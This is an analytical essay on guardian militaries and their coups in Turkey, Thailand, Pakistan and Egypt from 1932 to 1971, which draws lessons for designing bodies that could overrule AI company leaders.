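# Guardian militaries in Turkey, Thailand, Pakistan and Egypt, and what they imply for overruling AI company leaders

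## What a guardian military is

A guardian military is an army that claims a standing duty, called the guardian role, to protect the constitution, the state or the nation against its own government, and that acts on this claim. Turkey, Thailand, Pakistan and Egypt have each had one. Between 1932 and 2014, officers in these countries removed about twenty governments, usually saying they were saving the country from its rulers.

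An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to take it over. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls this problem the central concern of research on soldiers and governments, and adds that democracies ask officers to accept a difficult norm, that civilians have the right to be wrong. A guardian military rejects this norm. It regards correcting the government as part of its job, so it has a reason to remove a government as well as the means.

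In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), Samuel Finer asked why armies ever obey civilians, since they are better organised than their civilian rivals, have a strong emotional hold on the public and control nearly all the weapons. He argued that officers cannot run a complex economy by themselves and have no recognised right to govern. He thought the lack of a right to govern was the greater weakness, because a government that rests on force alone encourages anyone with more force to replace it. Iraq, for example, had six coups between 1936 and 1941. Officers who seize power therefore need a justification for governing, and a guardian role gives them one in advance.

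Some people similarly fear that the leaders of an AI company could misuse the systems they control. They propose an override body, meaning a board, trust, agency or court that could reverse the leaders' decisions or remove them. A few companies already have a body like this. But a body with that much power also needs oversight, and the four armies show what can happen without it.

### Coups, juntas and civilian control

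In a coup, part of the state, usually the army, illegally removes the government. In a coup by memorandum, commanders publish a warning and the government falls without troops having to move. Turkey's top generals removed Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel this way in 1971, when his party held a majority in parliament. A junta is the group of officers that rules after a coup.

Civilian control is the opposite arrangement, in which elected or appointed civilians have the last word over the armed forces. Much of it depends on administrative matters such as who promotes generals. Writing for the Thai news site Prachatai, the former activist Tattep Ruangprapaikitseree points to Thailand's Defence Act of 2008, which moved promotions from the civilian defence minister to a council that generals dominate. Ministers lost most of their say over who commands the army. Decisions that the military controls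 under a civilian government, such as these promotions, are called reserved powers.

Sarigil (2011), in *Civil-Military Relations Beyond Dichotomy*, distinguishes three kinds of army. A professional army defends the borders on civilian orders and generally stays neutral even when the government is incompetent. The other two kinds are "praetorian", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors and at times chose them. A predatory praetorian army wants power for itself, keeps it for long periods and rules by repression. A "popular praetorian" army intervenes as guardian of the regime, prefers to work behind the scenes and has the support of much of the public. Sarigil's model case of the popular kind is Turkey, where about two thirds of people surveyed from 2005 to 2008 had a great deal of confidence in the armed forces.

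The line between guardian and predator is harder to draw than this suggests. Sarigil counts the Brazilian army of the 1970s among the predators, but Samuel Huntington, in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), considered the Brazilian army perhaps the most explicit guardian anywhere, with a doctrine that obliged it to step in when the republic was in danger and then to withdraw. They differ because Sarigil was judging the generals' conduct, which included staying in power throughout the 1970s, rather than their doctrine. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell points out that officers with any sophistication will almost always say they are saving the nation from itself, so the claim alone is weak evidence of motive.

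Esen (2020) argues in *Praetorian Army in Action* that the Turkish army's guardian status was never clearly defined and that its officers disagreed about major political questions throughout the Cold War. After the 1960 coup, one faction of the junta wanted long military rule and another wanted a quick return to parliament. Elections were held in 1961 because the second faction purged the first. Many scholars had credited the whole army with voluntarily handing over power, but on Esen's account it deserves much less credit.

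### Nordlinger's moderator, guardian and ruler

The American political scientist Eric Nordlinger sorted interventionist armies by how much power they take. Shpak (2022), in *Indirect praetorianism*, sets out the scheme.

- A moderator vetoes decisions and may threaten a coup, but leaves civilians in office. Turkey's generals acted this way in 1971, when they forced Demirel out and let civilians form the next cabinet.
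- A guardian takes over the government to correct what it sees as the failings of the last one, and means to hand power back. Thai generals did so in 2006 and held an election at the end of 2007.
- A ruler wants to control the whole regime and change society. Egypt's Free Officers, the group around Gamal Abdel Nasser that seized power in 1952, ended the monarchy, redistributed land and stayed.

Nordlinger defines "guardian" more narrowly than the general sense of the term, because his guardians must govern. Turkish generals claimed a duty to protect the republic in both 1971 and 1980, but they governed only in 1980.

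The types also describe episodes better than they describe armies, because an army can change type. Nordlinger expected moderators to become guardians or rulers before long. Yasser El-Shimy, in *A Model of Praetorian States* (2016), describes how Egypt's army allowed a free presidential election and then, about a year later, removed the winner, Mohamed Morsi. He attributes this to changing risks and opportunities, arguing that the army tolerates civilians in government until one civilian party looks able to dominate it. Wangge (2016), in *Explaining the Military's Ruling Ambition in Egypt and Thailand*, found that both armies at first wanted only to restore order, and tightened their control once they had the chance. If that is right, an army's sincerity on the day of a coup is a poor guide to what it will do a year later.

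### Huntington and Finer on professional officers

Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) argues that the surest way to keep an army politically neutral is to make it more professional. The book is about how the United States could keep large forces during the Cold War without losing control of them. Huntington defined professionalism as expertise in organising violence, a sense of responsibility to the state as client, and loyalty to fellow officers. He argued that such a job takes up an officer's whole attention. The officer tells the government what the army needs, gives advice, carries out the decision and leaves politics to politicians. On this view, a professional army will serve any civilian group that holds legitimate authority.

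Finer's first objection was that the German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional, yet both intervened in politics. If a defender of Huntington answers that they were not *fully* professional, the theory becomes true by definition and no coup could count against it.

Finer's second objection, that professional pride can itself push officers into politics, matters more for guardians. He described three ways this can happen. Officers may see themselves as servants of the permanent state rather than of the government of the day. They may think that only specialists can judge the army's size, recruitment and weapons. And they may resent orders to act against the government's opponents at home. The first of these is an early form of the guardian role. Finer's example was General Douglas MacArthur, who said in 1952 that soldiers owed their allegiance to the country and its constitution,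 and that it was dangerous to think they owed it to the current executive. Finer thought MacArthur's own view was the dangerous one. Once officers separate the nation from the government, they "begin to invent their own private notion of the national interest", and can then easily replace the government's view with their own. He argued that an explicit belief in civilian supremacy restrains them, and that skill and discipline do not supply this belief.

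The Turkish coup of 1960 mostly supports Finer. Esen reports that the plotters were angry as professional soldiers, because the government had promoted its friends and turned senior commanders into sycophants. But they also had complaints about pay and status, and they acted outside the chain of command, which is unprofessional by any definition. By 1968 Huntington had shifted his emphasis, tying the politicisation of an army to the weakness of civilian parties and institutions. This is close to Finer's earlier point about public attachment to those institutions.

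### The parts of a guardian role

Huntington compared guardian armies to the United States Supreme Court, since both veto acts of elected politicians that depart from the essentials of the system. But the court has limits that guardian armies lack. It must wait for someone to bring a case, it can strike down a law but cannot govern, its role ends with the judgment, and Congress can impeach the judges. Comparing guardians therefore means asking what they protect, who decides that it is in danger, what they may do, when they must stop and who can punish them.

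A guardian military may claim to protect something harder to identify than borders, such as a republic's character. Until 2013, Turkey's armed forces were responsible for protecting "the Turkish soil, Constitution and the Republic of Turkey", as translated in Daily Sabah's *Turkey’s democracy further strengthened by amendment to Article 35* (2013). Pawakapan argues in *The Making of Thailand’s Praetorian State* that defending the monarchy became the Thai army's main source of legitimacy for interfering in politics. What a military says it protects may also differ from what it actually protects. Huntington read the 1960 coup in Turkey as an attempt to keep out leaders whom conservative rural voters supported. In Latin America, too, guardians were increasingly protecting the political order from its voters. Huntington noted that the share of coups there that fell in the year before a scheduled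 election or the four months after one rose from 12 per cent between 1935 and 1944 to 56 per cent between 1955 and 1964.

*Who decides that there is danger.* The trigger is the condition that entitles a guardian to act, together with who decides that it is met. In all four countries the army decided. The preamble to *The Constitution of the Republic of Turkey* (1982), which the generals' regime produced, says that civil war was approaching and that the 1980 coup answered a call from the Turkish nation, but no institution had the job of issuing or refusing such a call.

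Finer's scale of military intervention runs from ordinary lawful influence, through threats and blackmail, to replacing one civilian government with another, and finally to military rule. A duty to "protect" does not limit how far along this scale a guardian military may go.

Guardian militaries promise to hold power only briefly, but outsiders cannot tell when the promise is made whether the military will keep it. After the 2014 coup in Thailand, General Prayuth Chan-ocha announced elections for October 2015, but the country did not vote until March 2019.

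Usually nobody can punish a guardian military. According to Ruangprapaikitseree, nearly every Thai constitution written after a coup has contained an amnesty clause that protects the coup makers from prosecution. In Pakistan, judges reached a similar result through the doctrine of necessity, the argument that an otherwise unlawful act is valid because it was needed to save the state.

Huntington thought this combination corrupted both sides, though he considered the possibility that each would behave better for fear of the other. Civilians answer for results but know that the army can veto what they do, so they never build real power. Officers have the power and can hand problems back to the civilians when governing gets hard.

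### The four countries compared

| Country | Successful coups | What the army said it protected | Legal text it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1960, 1980; by memorandum or pressure in 1971 and 1997 | The secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded | The army's Internal Service Law, Article 35 |
| Thailand | 1932, 1933, 1947, 1948, 1951, 1957, 1958, 1971, 1976, 1977, 1991, 2006, 2014 | The nation and, from 1947, the monarchy | The Martial Law Act of 1914 in 2006 and 2014; new charters with amnesty clauses afterwards |
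| Pakistan | 1958, 1969, 1977, 1999 | The country's unity and order, against corrupt or quarrelling politicians | No guardian clause; proclamations of martial law or emergency, most of which courts later approved |
| Egypt | 1952, 2013 | The nation against a corrupt monarchy; later the state against civil conflict | None at the time; in 2013 the generals cited mass protests. A guardian clause came in 2019 |

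Of the four militaries, only Turkey's had a standing law, Article 35, that charged it with protecting the republic. Arsu (2013) reported in *Turkey's Parliament Moves Quickly to Curb Army's Political Power* that generals had often cited the article as legal backing for overthrowing governments. Esen traces the duty to a law of 1935, while Trend's *President Gul approves bill to change coup article* dates the article to the aftermath of the 1960 coup. Both dates are defensible because a new law in 1961 restated the older duty. The other three militaries acted as guardians without such an article, so removing one may do less than its critics hope.

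Which events count as coups depends on the definition. The usual count for Thailand is 12 or 13 successful coups. ConstitutionNet gives ten between 1932 and 1991, then describes those of 2006 and 2014. The total is 12 if the ten include the 1991 coup and 13 if they do not. Several cases are borderline. Civil servants joined army officers in the 1932 takeover, which ended an absolute monarchy. In 1948 officers made a prime minister resign without seizing the capital, and in 1971 a military ruler overthrew his own parliament.

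Esen counts four successful coups in Turkey, plus failed attempts in 1962, 1963 and 2016. Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* calls only the 1960 and 1980 interventions coups. It treats those of 1971 and 1997 as ultimatums, along with a warning that the general staff posted online in 2007. Shpak classes the 2007 warning as a "veto coup", though the government survived it.

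*Lecture 9* (Petersen, 2003) lists General Yahya Khan's 1969 takeover in Pakistan alongside those of 1958 and 1977. Some counts leave it out because the outgoing president, himself a general, handed Yahya power. Egypt's doubtful case is February 2011, when the generals helped push out President Hosni Mubarak during mass protests and then governed until Morsi's election.

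## 1932 to 1960: the first takeovers in Thailand, Egypt, Pakistan and Turkey

### Thailand: from the constitution to the king

The Thai army first took power to limit the king's power. On 24 June 1932 the People's Party, a group of officers and civil servants, seized Bangkok and ended the absolute monarchy. Their first announcement, which the lawyer Pridi Banomyong drafted, accused King Prajadhipok of placing himself above the law and declared that "our country belongs to the people". It also invited him to stay on as king under a constitution, and he did.

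The new rulers promised full democracy in stages. They would appoint the first assembly themselves. Voters would then choose half of the members, and the appointed half would leave once more than half the population had finished primary school, or after ten years at the latest. A country with few schools had some reason to go slowly. But the People's Party also had enough control of the assembly to move the deadline, and in 1940 the assembly extended it from ten years to twenty.

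In the 1930s Thai officers justified the use of force as a defence of the constitution. When the prime minister closed the assembly in 1933, Colonel Phraya Phahon removed him and reopened it. Later that year the government defeated a royalist revolt led by Prince Boworadet, and then put up a monument in Bangkok to the constitution's defenders. The monument disappeared one night in December 2018, and no public body has admitted moving it.

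The 1947 coup began the shift towards the monarchy. In June 1946 the young King Ananda Mahidol had died of an unexplained gunshot wound, and royalists blamed Pridi, who was then prime minister. In November 1947 officers under Phin Choonhavan, a retired general, overthrew a government of Pridi's allies. They complained of corruption, the cost of living and insults to the army, and said they would explain the king's death. Their charter let the throne appoint an upper house. The royalist Democrat Party accepted the coup, and its leader, Khuang Aphaiwong, became prime minister. Five months later the same officers made Khuang resign and replaced him with Field Marshal Phibun Songkhram, the wartime dictator.

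Sarit Thanarat, the army commander, completed the shift. Phibun's party won the February 1957 election by open fraud, students protested, and Sarit took their side. In September his troops drove Phibun out, and King Bhumibol named Sarit "Defender of the Capital" the same day. Sarit's supporters had a reasonable case then, since Phibun had stolen an election and Sarit allowed another in December. But in October 1958 Sarit staged a second coup, this time against a government led by his own deputy, who cooperated. He abolished the constitution, dissolved parliament and banned political parties, citing the danger of communism. His Revolutionary Council announced that other institutions might have to change but the monarchy would not.

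Kongkirati argues in *Thailand* (2024) that Sarit revived the monarchy, with American support, to legitimise his own rule and unite the public against communism. In 1960 Sarit's government moved the national day from 24 June, the date of the 1932 revolution, to the king's birthday.

The change suited a military ruler, because anyone can check a general's conduct against a constitution, while loyalty to a king does not limit how the general treats everyone else. Sarit governed under an interim charter of twenty articles, one of which let him order executions without trial. He promised a permanent constitution, but it did not appear until 1968, more than four years after his death. New constitutions were a normal result of Thai coups anyway. ConstitutionNet finds that eight of the ten coups between 1932 and 1991 led to one. Voters could do little about it because governments controlled all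 nine general elections between 1933 and 1973, as Kongkirati notes. The army was later worse off for having revived the monarchy, which became a political power in its own right.

### Egypt: a clean-up that became a regime

Egypt's Free Officers were mostly majors and colonels in their thirties, angry about the army's defeat in Palestine in 1948 and 1949. They seized Cairo on the night of 22 July 1952. The next morning one of them, Anwar Sadat, read a statement on the radio in the name of General Muhammad Naguib, an older and popular officer they had chosen as their public leader. It blamed the country's troubles on "bribery, mischief, and the absence of governmental stability". Much of it concerned the army, which it claimed had fallen under the command of traitors and fools. It said the officers had therefore purged the army, which would now serve the nation under the constitution.

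At first the officers acted as if they meant it. They installed a civilian prime minister, Ali Maher, made King Farouk abdicate in favour of his infant son, told the political parties to purge themselves, and announced elections for February 1953. The constitution arguably required the old parliament to meet and approve the regents for the new king. But the State Council, the country's highest administrative court, headed by the jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri, advised them that this was unnecessary, so they never had to face a parliament.

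The promised election did not take place. The officers pushed Ali Maher out in September 1952 when he resisted their plan to break up large estates. In December they abolished the constitution, and in January 1953 they dissolved the parties and declared a three-year transition. In June they abolished the monarchy and made Naguib president.

Naguib wanted to bring back parliament, while Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had organised the coup, wanted the officers' Revolutionary Command Council to stay in charge. When Naguib resigned in February 1954, cavalry officers mutinied in his favour and crowds filled the streets, so the council took him back. In March it announced that it would dissolve itself in July and allow parties again. Nasser's allies then arranged a transport strike and demonstrations against restoring parliament. A crowd broke into the State Council during the protests and beat al-Sanhuri,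 who by now favoured a return to constitutional rule. The Revolutionary Command Council cancelled its concessions, and Nasser became prime minister in April.

The Muslim Brotherhood had welcomed the 1952 coup, but after one of its members shot at Nasser in October 1954, the government hanged six men and imprisoned thousands of the movement's supporters. In November Nasser removed Naguib and put him under house arrest. The transition ended on schedule in 1956, with a new constitution and a presidential vote in which Nasser was the only candidate and officially won 99.9 per cent.

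The officers' supporters pointed to results that the old parliament had failed to deliver. The land reform of September 1952 limited holdings to 200 feddans (about 84 hectares) a person, and in 1954 Nasser got Britain to agree to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal. The political scientist Lucian Pye gave a more general argument for this kind of rule, that armies could be the critical group in building new nations. Koryan (2001) cites this argument in *The Role of the Military in Turkish and Egyptian Politics* and thinks it fits Egypt. The argument may well explain why many Egyptians accepted the regime, but it does not explain why land reform or a British withdrawal required Egypt to do without competing parties for more than twenty years.

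### Pakistan: the president who called in the army

Iskandar Mirza, a former soldier and senior official, became Pakistan's first president in 1956, under a constitution that he swore to "preserve, protect and defend". Four prime ministers held office in the next thirty months. By October 1958 the last of them, Feroz Khan Noon, had 26 ministers of various ranks in an assembly of 80 members, and a brawl in East Pakistan's assembly had just killed its deputy speaker. The country's first national election was due in February 1959.

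On the night of 7 October Mirza abrogated the constitution, dismissed the national and provincial governments, dissolved the assemblies, abolished all parties and declared martial law. He appointed the army's commander-in-chief, General Ayub Khan, to administer it and placed all the armed forces under him. In his proclamation, reprinted in the history *Roots Of Dictatorship In Pakistan (1954-1971)* (2024), Mirza accused politicians of corruption, of exploiting Islam and of preparing to rig the coming election. Some people considered the constitution sacred, he wrote, but "more sacred than the Constitution or anything else is the country". This is the guardian role in its plainest form, because it allows whoever speaks for the country to set the constitution aside. On his legal authority, TIME's *Pakistan to be happier freer* quotes him telling reporters that he had "only the sanction of my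 conscience".

Mirza also had a personal motive. Arneson (1958), in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, told the US secretary of state that Mirza dreaded defeat by Noon's coalition, and that he and Ayub probably expected the election to strengthen the Bengalis of East Pakistan at the expense of the west, where both men had their support. According to *Roots Of Dictatorship In Pakistan (1954-1971)*, the parties agreed on almost nothing except that Mirza should not stay on as president, but they were beginning to form alliances that could have produced a stable government. The takeover came four months before the vote, which fits this explanation.

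Ayub and Mirza disagreed about who had started the coup. Ayub told TIME he had warned Mirza that the armed forces would force a change if the president did not act. Mirza insisted, in memoirs quoted in the biography *Iskandar Mirza* (2024), that the army had put no pressure on him and that he had written the proclamation by hand, without help. Mirza certainly prepared for the coup. *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of South Asian Affairs* (Bartlett, 1958) records that he told the American ambassador on 4 October that he would take over within days. The two men probably needed each other, since Mirza's office made the coup look official and Ayub had the troops to carry it out.

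The partnership broke down over how long martial law should last. On 8 October Mirza wrote to friendly governments that he meant to lift it after a month. Ayub, in a broadcast the same day, promised to restore democracy "of the type that people can understand and work", but said the timing would depend on events. On 17 October, after Mirza had repeated his assurance in public, Ayub announced that martial law would end only when it had served its purpose. He described that purpose as clearing up the country's political, social, economic and administrative mess, a task with no fixed end that let him stay as long as he liked.

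On the morning of 27 October Mirza swore Ayub in as prime minister. The two had tea for the newsreel cameras, and when Ayub blinked in the lights Mirza told him, according to TIME, "You've got to learn to be an actor." At about ten that night three generals, Azam Khan, Burki and Sheikh, came to the president's house with armed troops and told Mirza to resign. When he asked why, they said it was in the interest of the country. His son later said that Mirza tried to telephone the American and British ambassadors, got no reply, corrected the English in the resignation letter and signed it. The army flew him to Quetta and, a few days later, sent him into exile in London, where he died in 1969.

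Ayub gave two reasons for removing Mirza, according to the Indian deputy foreign minister's summary in *Calling Attention to Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (Parliament of India, 1958). He wanted to end the appearance of dual control, and he thought Mirza had been too close to the politicians who had misbehaved. Ayub also claimed in his memoirs that Mirza had telephoned an air force officer and tried to have three generals arrested. Mirza denied this and pointed out that two of the three were seven hundred miles away. If Ayub was right, he was partly defending himself, but Mirza's plot would itself have been an attempt to regain control of an army that no longer obeyed him.

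By then Mirza had no means left to defend himself. He had dissolved the parliament, parties and cabinet that might have objected to his removal. A presidential order of 10 October barred the courts from issuing writs against the martial law administrator, and on the day Mirza fell the Supreme Court accepted the coup as lawful in the *Dosso* case. Ayub's authority no longer clearly came from Mirza, because Ayub's proclamation of martial law had not mentioned any appointment by the president. The generals answered Mirza's question with the argument he had made on 7 October, that the country's interest comes before its constitution.

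Mirza had relied on the army in this way before. In March 1953, when he was a civil servant running the defence ministry, religious riots broke out in Lahore and the cabinet could not decide what to do. By his own account, he walked out of the meeting, telephoned the local commander, Azam Khan, and told him to declare martial law without waiting for further orders. Azam Khan was one of the three generals who came to remove Mirza from office in 1958. The army restored order within days, and gained experience of civil government and a reputation for being good at it.

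The coup was popular at first. TIME reported general relief, a fall of 10 to 15 per cent in the prices of soap, cereals and other goods, and the disappearance of the black market in currency. The newspaper Dawn also welcomed Mirza's departure, saying it served the country's larger interest and removed the risk of "divided counsels". Some of this support was surely sincere, because people were disgusted with the politicians. But under martial law, hoarding grain was punishable by death and spreading disaffection towards the army by fourteen years in prison. Prices fell partly because shopkeepers were frightened, and Dawn was censored, so its praise is poor evidence of public opinion.

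Martial law lasted until June 1962. Mirza had promised to put a new constitution to a referendum, but Ayub issued his without one. Ayub gave up power in 1969 after months of mass protest, and Pakistan held its first national general election in December 1970, almost twelve years late.

### Turkey: elections after a hanging

Turkey's officers acted against Adnan Menderes, a prime minister who had won three elections. In April 1960 his Democrat Party used its majority in parliament to set up a commission of its own deputies to investigate the opposition. The commission could ban political activity, close newspapers and imprison people. Students protested, police fired on them, and the government declared martial law in Istanbul and Ankara, which made the army responsible for controlling the crowds.

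Early on 27 May Colonel Alparslan Türkeş announced on the radio that the armed forces had taken over "to prevent fratricide". He promised free elections as soon as possible, under a neutral administration that would hand power to whichever party won. He said the move was not directed against any person or class. A National Unity Committee of 38 officers took charge under General Cemal Gürsel, the former commander of the land forces.

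A group of law professors under Sıddık Sami Onar, the rector of Istanbul University, defended the 1960 coup from the start, declaring that the government had lost its legitimacy by breaking the constitution. Some later writers have called it a democratic coup. The case for it is better than the case for Mirza's or Sarit's coup, because a government that can investigate and silence its opponents may never lose an election, and Turkey then had no constitutional court to stop it. But Menderes had announced two days before the coup that the commission had finished its work, and an election was due by the following year, though nobody can know whether it would have been fair.

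Despite the assurance about persons, the committee put nearly 600 members and associates of the old government on trial before a special court on the island of Yassıada. The court passed fifteen death sentences, and the committee confirmed three. It hanged the foreign and finance ministers on 16 September 1961 and Menderes the next day, four weeks before the election.

The officers kept their promise of elections because the fourteen committee members who wanted to stay in power, including Türkeş, had been purged in November 1960. Turks voted in October 1961, about seventeen months after the coup. İsmet İnönü's Republican People's Party, the main opposition party of the 1950s, came first with about 37 per cent, but two new parties competing for the Democrats' old voters together took about 48 per cent. Alarmed officers signed a protocol threatening to intervene again before parliament could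 meet. They held back after the party leaders agreed to make Gürsel president and not to seek an amnesty for the convicted Democrats. Civilians returned to government on the officers' terms, and the new constitution and laws gave the army a permanent say in it.

### The promises and what became of them

| Coup | Danger named | Promised end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 1932 | A king above the law | Fully elected assembly within ten years | Extended to twenty years in 1940 |
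| Thailand, 1958 | Communism | A new constitution, no date | Constitution in 1968, election in 1969 |
| Egypt, 1952 | Bribery, instability and traitors in command of the army | Elections in February 1953 | No elections; parties banned and Nasser in control by late 1954 |
| Pakistan, 1958 | Corrupt politicians and the break-up of the country | One month (Mirza); when the mess was cleared up (Ayub) | Martial law until 1962, first general election in 1970 |
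| Turkey, 1960 | Violence between political camps | Elections as soon as possible | Elections in October 1961 |

Setting a date for elections did little to bind the officers. Egypt's officers promised elections in a particular month and did not hold them. Turkey's officers held an election fairly soon, though they had set no date. How the officers described the danger may have mattered more. In their announcement, Turkey's officers blamed a deadlock between parties, which an election could plausibly settle. In Pakistan, Mirza and Ayub blamed the politicians as a class, and Mirza argued that an election would only bring the same people back. Once officers have said that, they cannot hold an early election without admitting that they were wrong or that the politicians have improved.

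The other difference is who won the struggles inside the juntas. The officers who wanted a return to parliament lost in Egypt in March 1954 and won in Turkey in November 1960, and neither result was certain beforehand. In Pakistan, Mirza wanted a short period of martial law but commanded no soldiers. Four countries are too few to prove much, but the wording of a promise never seems to have restrained officers who had the upper hand and wanted to stay in power.

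Civilians helped with nearly all of these coups. Koryan warns that drawing a sharp line between soldiers and civilians hides this cooperation, and gives the example of the Yön group, Turkish intellectuals who urged the army to take power in the 1960s. The civilians who helped often fared badly afterwards. Khuang lost office within five months, al-Sanhuri was beaten in his own court, and Mirza spent the rest of his life in exile. İnönü, who had opposed Menderes, fared better. He became prime minister after the 1961 election and governed until 1965, though he had to put down attempted coups in 1962 and 1963.

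## 1960 to 1983: Turkey writes the army's guardian role into law

### A constitution that justified a coup

On the night after the 1960 coup, the junta sent for law professors to work on a constitution. General Cemal Madanoğlu, who was then in charge of the junta's political direction, did not know whom to ask, so he went to the house of an academic he had met at dinner two weeks earlier and asked him to write down some names (Camelio 2015, *The Military Seize the Law*). An envoy then collected eight Istanbul law professors from their homes and flew them to Ankara. Their chairman, Sıddık Sami Onar, was an expert in administrative law, and others taught criminal or civil law. According to Camelio, the officers cared more about the professors' prestige than their speciality, because having eminent jurists work on the constitution would make the coup look legitimate.

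The professors promised a draft within a month, but the constitution took a year. They disagreed with each other and then with the officers, who had to hand the work to a Constituent Assembly. The junta sat as one of its two chambers. *Turkey's Search for a New Constitution* (2012) points out that the generals of 1980 copied this arrangement. Camelio thinks the officers of 1960 gradually lost control of the process, and the constitution's text supports this view, since it guaranteed new social rights and created a Constitutional Court that could strike down laws. Voters approved it in July 1961 by 6.3 million to 3.9 million.

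The constitution still justified the coup and protected the officers who led it. In the government's English edition, *The Turkish Constitution as Amended*, the preamble attributes the coup to the nation, "exercising her right to resist a political power which had lost its legality". Temporary Article 4 barred any criminal, financial or legal claim over the decisions of the junta and its government. The junta's members also became senators for life. Anyone planning another coup could now cite the constitution as a precedent for soldiers judging a government illegal and removing it in the nation's name.

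### Article 35

On 4 January 1961, two days before the Constituent Assembly first met, the junta passed a new Internal Service Law for the armed forces. In the English version in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Parliament OKs change on coup pretext article*, Article 35 made it their duty to "protect and safeguard" the homeland and the Republic "as stipulated by the Constitution". In the Turkish original, the phrase about the constitution describes the Republic rather than the duty, so the army had to protect the kind of republic that the constitution laid down. Article 2 of the constitution defined that republic as a democratic, secular and social state under the rule of law. An officer could therefore argue that even an elected government was attacking the Republic he had to protect if it weakened secularism.

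The new law restated a duty from a 1935 law. An essay from Middle East Forum, an American think tank, places that duty in Article 34 of the older law, while Esen places it in Article 35. The wording changed little, but the politics had changed. In 1935 Turkey had a single party, and its president and many ministers were former officers. Fevzi Çakmak, the chief of the general staff, kept the army loyal in exchange for the freedom to run it as he chose. Protecting the Republic and obeying the government were the same thing in practice. By 1961 several parties competed for power, and the army had just overthrown one of them.

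Article 35 did not name anyone to judge whether the Republic was in danger. It did not specify whether safeguarding it meant advising ministers, threatening them or arresting them, and it set no point at which the army had to stop.

A lawyer could fairly read the article as a duty to fight when the government gave the order. Article 110 of the constitution made the cabinet answerable to parliament for national security and the chief of the general staff responsible to the prime minister. Article 43 of the Internal Service Law placed the armed forces outside politics and forbade soldiers to join parties. The constitutions of 1961 and 1982 both gave responsibility for national security to the cabinet, so Middle East Forum's essay is wrong to claim that each Turkish constitution made the military responsible for protecting the state from internal and external challenges. But the essay is right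 that generations of officials took the service law as permission to intervene. Officers could reconcile intervention with the ban on politics by regarding the defence of the Republic as above politics, an attitude Finer had warned about.

Temporary Article 4 also barred challenges in the Constitutional Court to laws that the junta had passed before 6 January 1961 to establish a democratic regime. The Internal Service Law was passed before that date, though whether it served that purpose is debatable. Parliament could still have changed Article 35 by an ordinary vote at any time, but did not do so until 2013.

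### The National Security Council

Article 111 of the 1961 constitution also gave commanders a regular seat beside ministers by creating the National Security Council. The president chaired the council, and ministers, the chief of the general staff and representatives of the army, navy and air force attended. The council gave the cabinet its basic views on national security to help it make decisions.

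Some drafters saw the risk. A subcommittee of the Constituent Assembly's constitutional commission argued that the new body should only coordinate and assist, since the government was the supreme authority on defence, and that the chief of the general staff should be its only military member. The assembly still included representatives of the other services.

Later writers usually describe the council as a means for generals to supervise politicians. Esen adds that its designers also wanted to calm junior officers, who might stop plotting if they knew the military could influence the government. This would strengthen the generals against their own subordinates as well as against ministers. The second purpose helps explain why civilians accepted the council, since in 1961 they had more to fear from colonels than from generals.

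The constitution also made the chief of the general staff answer to the prime minister instead of the defence ministry, reversing a change made in 1949. In 1966 the Constitutional Court struck down the old law that had put him under the ministry. Defence ministers could no longer give him orders, and prime ministers rarely had the time or the courage to.

### The colonels' coups of 1962 and 1963

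The law gave "the armed forces" a single duty while officers were still fighting over who spoke for them. The junta had forced about 5,000 officers into early retirement, and many of those who remained resented taking orders from its members. Some formed a secret group, the Armed Forces Union. In June 1961 General Gürsel, the head of the junta, removed the air force commander to break up the group. Its members sent Gürsel an ultimatum demanding the commander's return, and he gave way.

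Colonel Talat Aydemir, who commanded the Military Academy in Ankara, thought İsmet İnönü too old to govern and did not want him back as prime minister. On 9 February 1962, 37 of the 59 generals and colonels at a meeting signed a call for a coup. The chief of the general staff, Cevdet Sunay, refused to support it and told Aydemir privately that the army could intervene only if İnönü died or resigned. Aydemir answered that the generals did not control their own units.

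On 22 February the government retired Aydemir and his allies, and he brought his cadets onto the streets. Other units joined him, including the presidential guard regiment. They surrounded parliament and the presidential palace but captured neither. İnönü refused to negotiate and made the hesitant generals take a firm line. Sunay then broadcast a message against the coup, which showed wavering officers that the high command did not support it. Aydemir surrendered after midnight.

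Aydemir tried again on 20 May 1963, this time as a retired colonel with few troops. His men seized the Ankara radio station and read out an announcement in his name. Esen argues that using his name ruined the attempt, because officers who heard it knew at once that no senior commander was involved. İnönü expelled every cadet from the academy, and the state executed Aydemir in 1964.

Aydemir could invoke Article 35 as legitimately as any general, since it placed the duty on the armed forces without mentioning rank. He failed because other officers did not expect him to win. Later plotters concluded that they needed a political programme and the support of generals.

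### The memorandum of 12 March 1971

Süleyman Demirel's Justice Party won a second majority in 1969, but strikes, student violence and a currency devaluation in August 1970 weakened his government. A group of officers influenced by left-wing journals such as *Yön* decided that parliament could deliver neither rapid development nor social justice. They planned to close every party and rule through a Revolutionary Council, with the land forces commander, Faruk Gürler, as president and the air force commander, Muhsin Batur, as prime minister. Both men reportedly gave the plan their tacit approval.

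The plotters met for the last time on 9 March 1971. Gürler asked them to wait for a conference of senior commanders the next day, and Batur then backed out too. Memduh Tağmaç, the chief of the general staff, had learned of the plot from the intelligence service. He had not wanted to overthrow Demirel, and thought the army should act only if the government completely lost control of public order. But he was more afraid that his own junior officers might act without the high command if it did nothing.

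The memorandum was a compromise between these factions. On 12 March Tağmaç and the three service commanders had it read on public radio. They demanded a strong new government to carry out reforms, and threatened that the armed forces would otherwise take over, in line with their legal duty to protect the Republic. According to Trend, the armed forces cited Article 35 as their legal basis in 1971 and again in 1980. Neither President Sunay, a former chief of the general staff, nor the opposition leaders supported Demirel, who resigned the same day.

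Article 35 therefore gave the commanders a public reason for an act they had planned largely to control other soldiers. In 1960 the coup's defenders could at least argue that nobody else could check a parliamentary majority. By 1971 Turkey had a Constitutional Court that could annul laws and try ministers. But the generals were complaining about disorder and weak government, which no court could fix, and it is harder to see why soldiers were better judges of that than voters.

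The new government under Nihat Erim promised reform but soon turned to repression. The commanders purged the officers behind the 9 March plot. In April the cabinet declared martial law in eleven provinces, closed the Workers' Party and arrested union leaders and academics, including two of the law professors who had helped write the 1961 constitution. Eleven reformist ministers later resigned.

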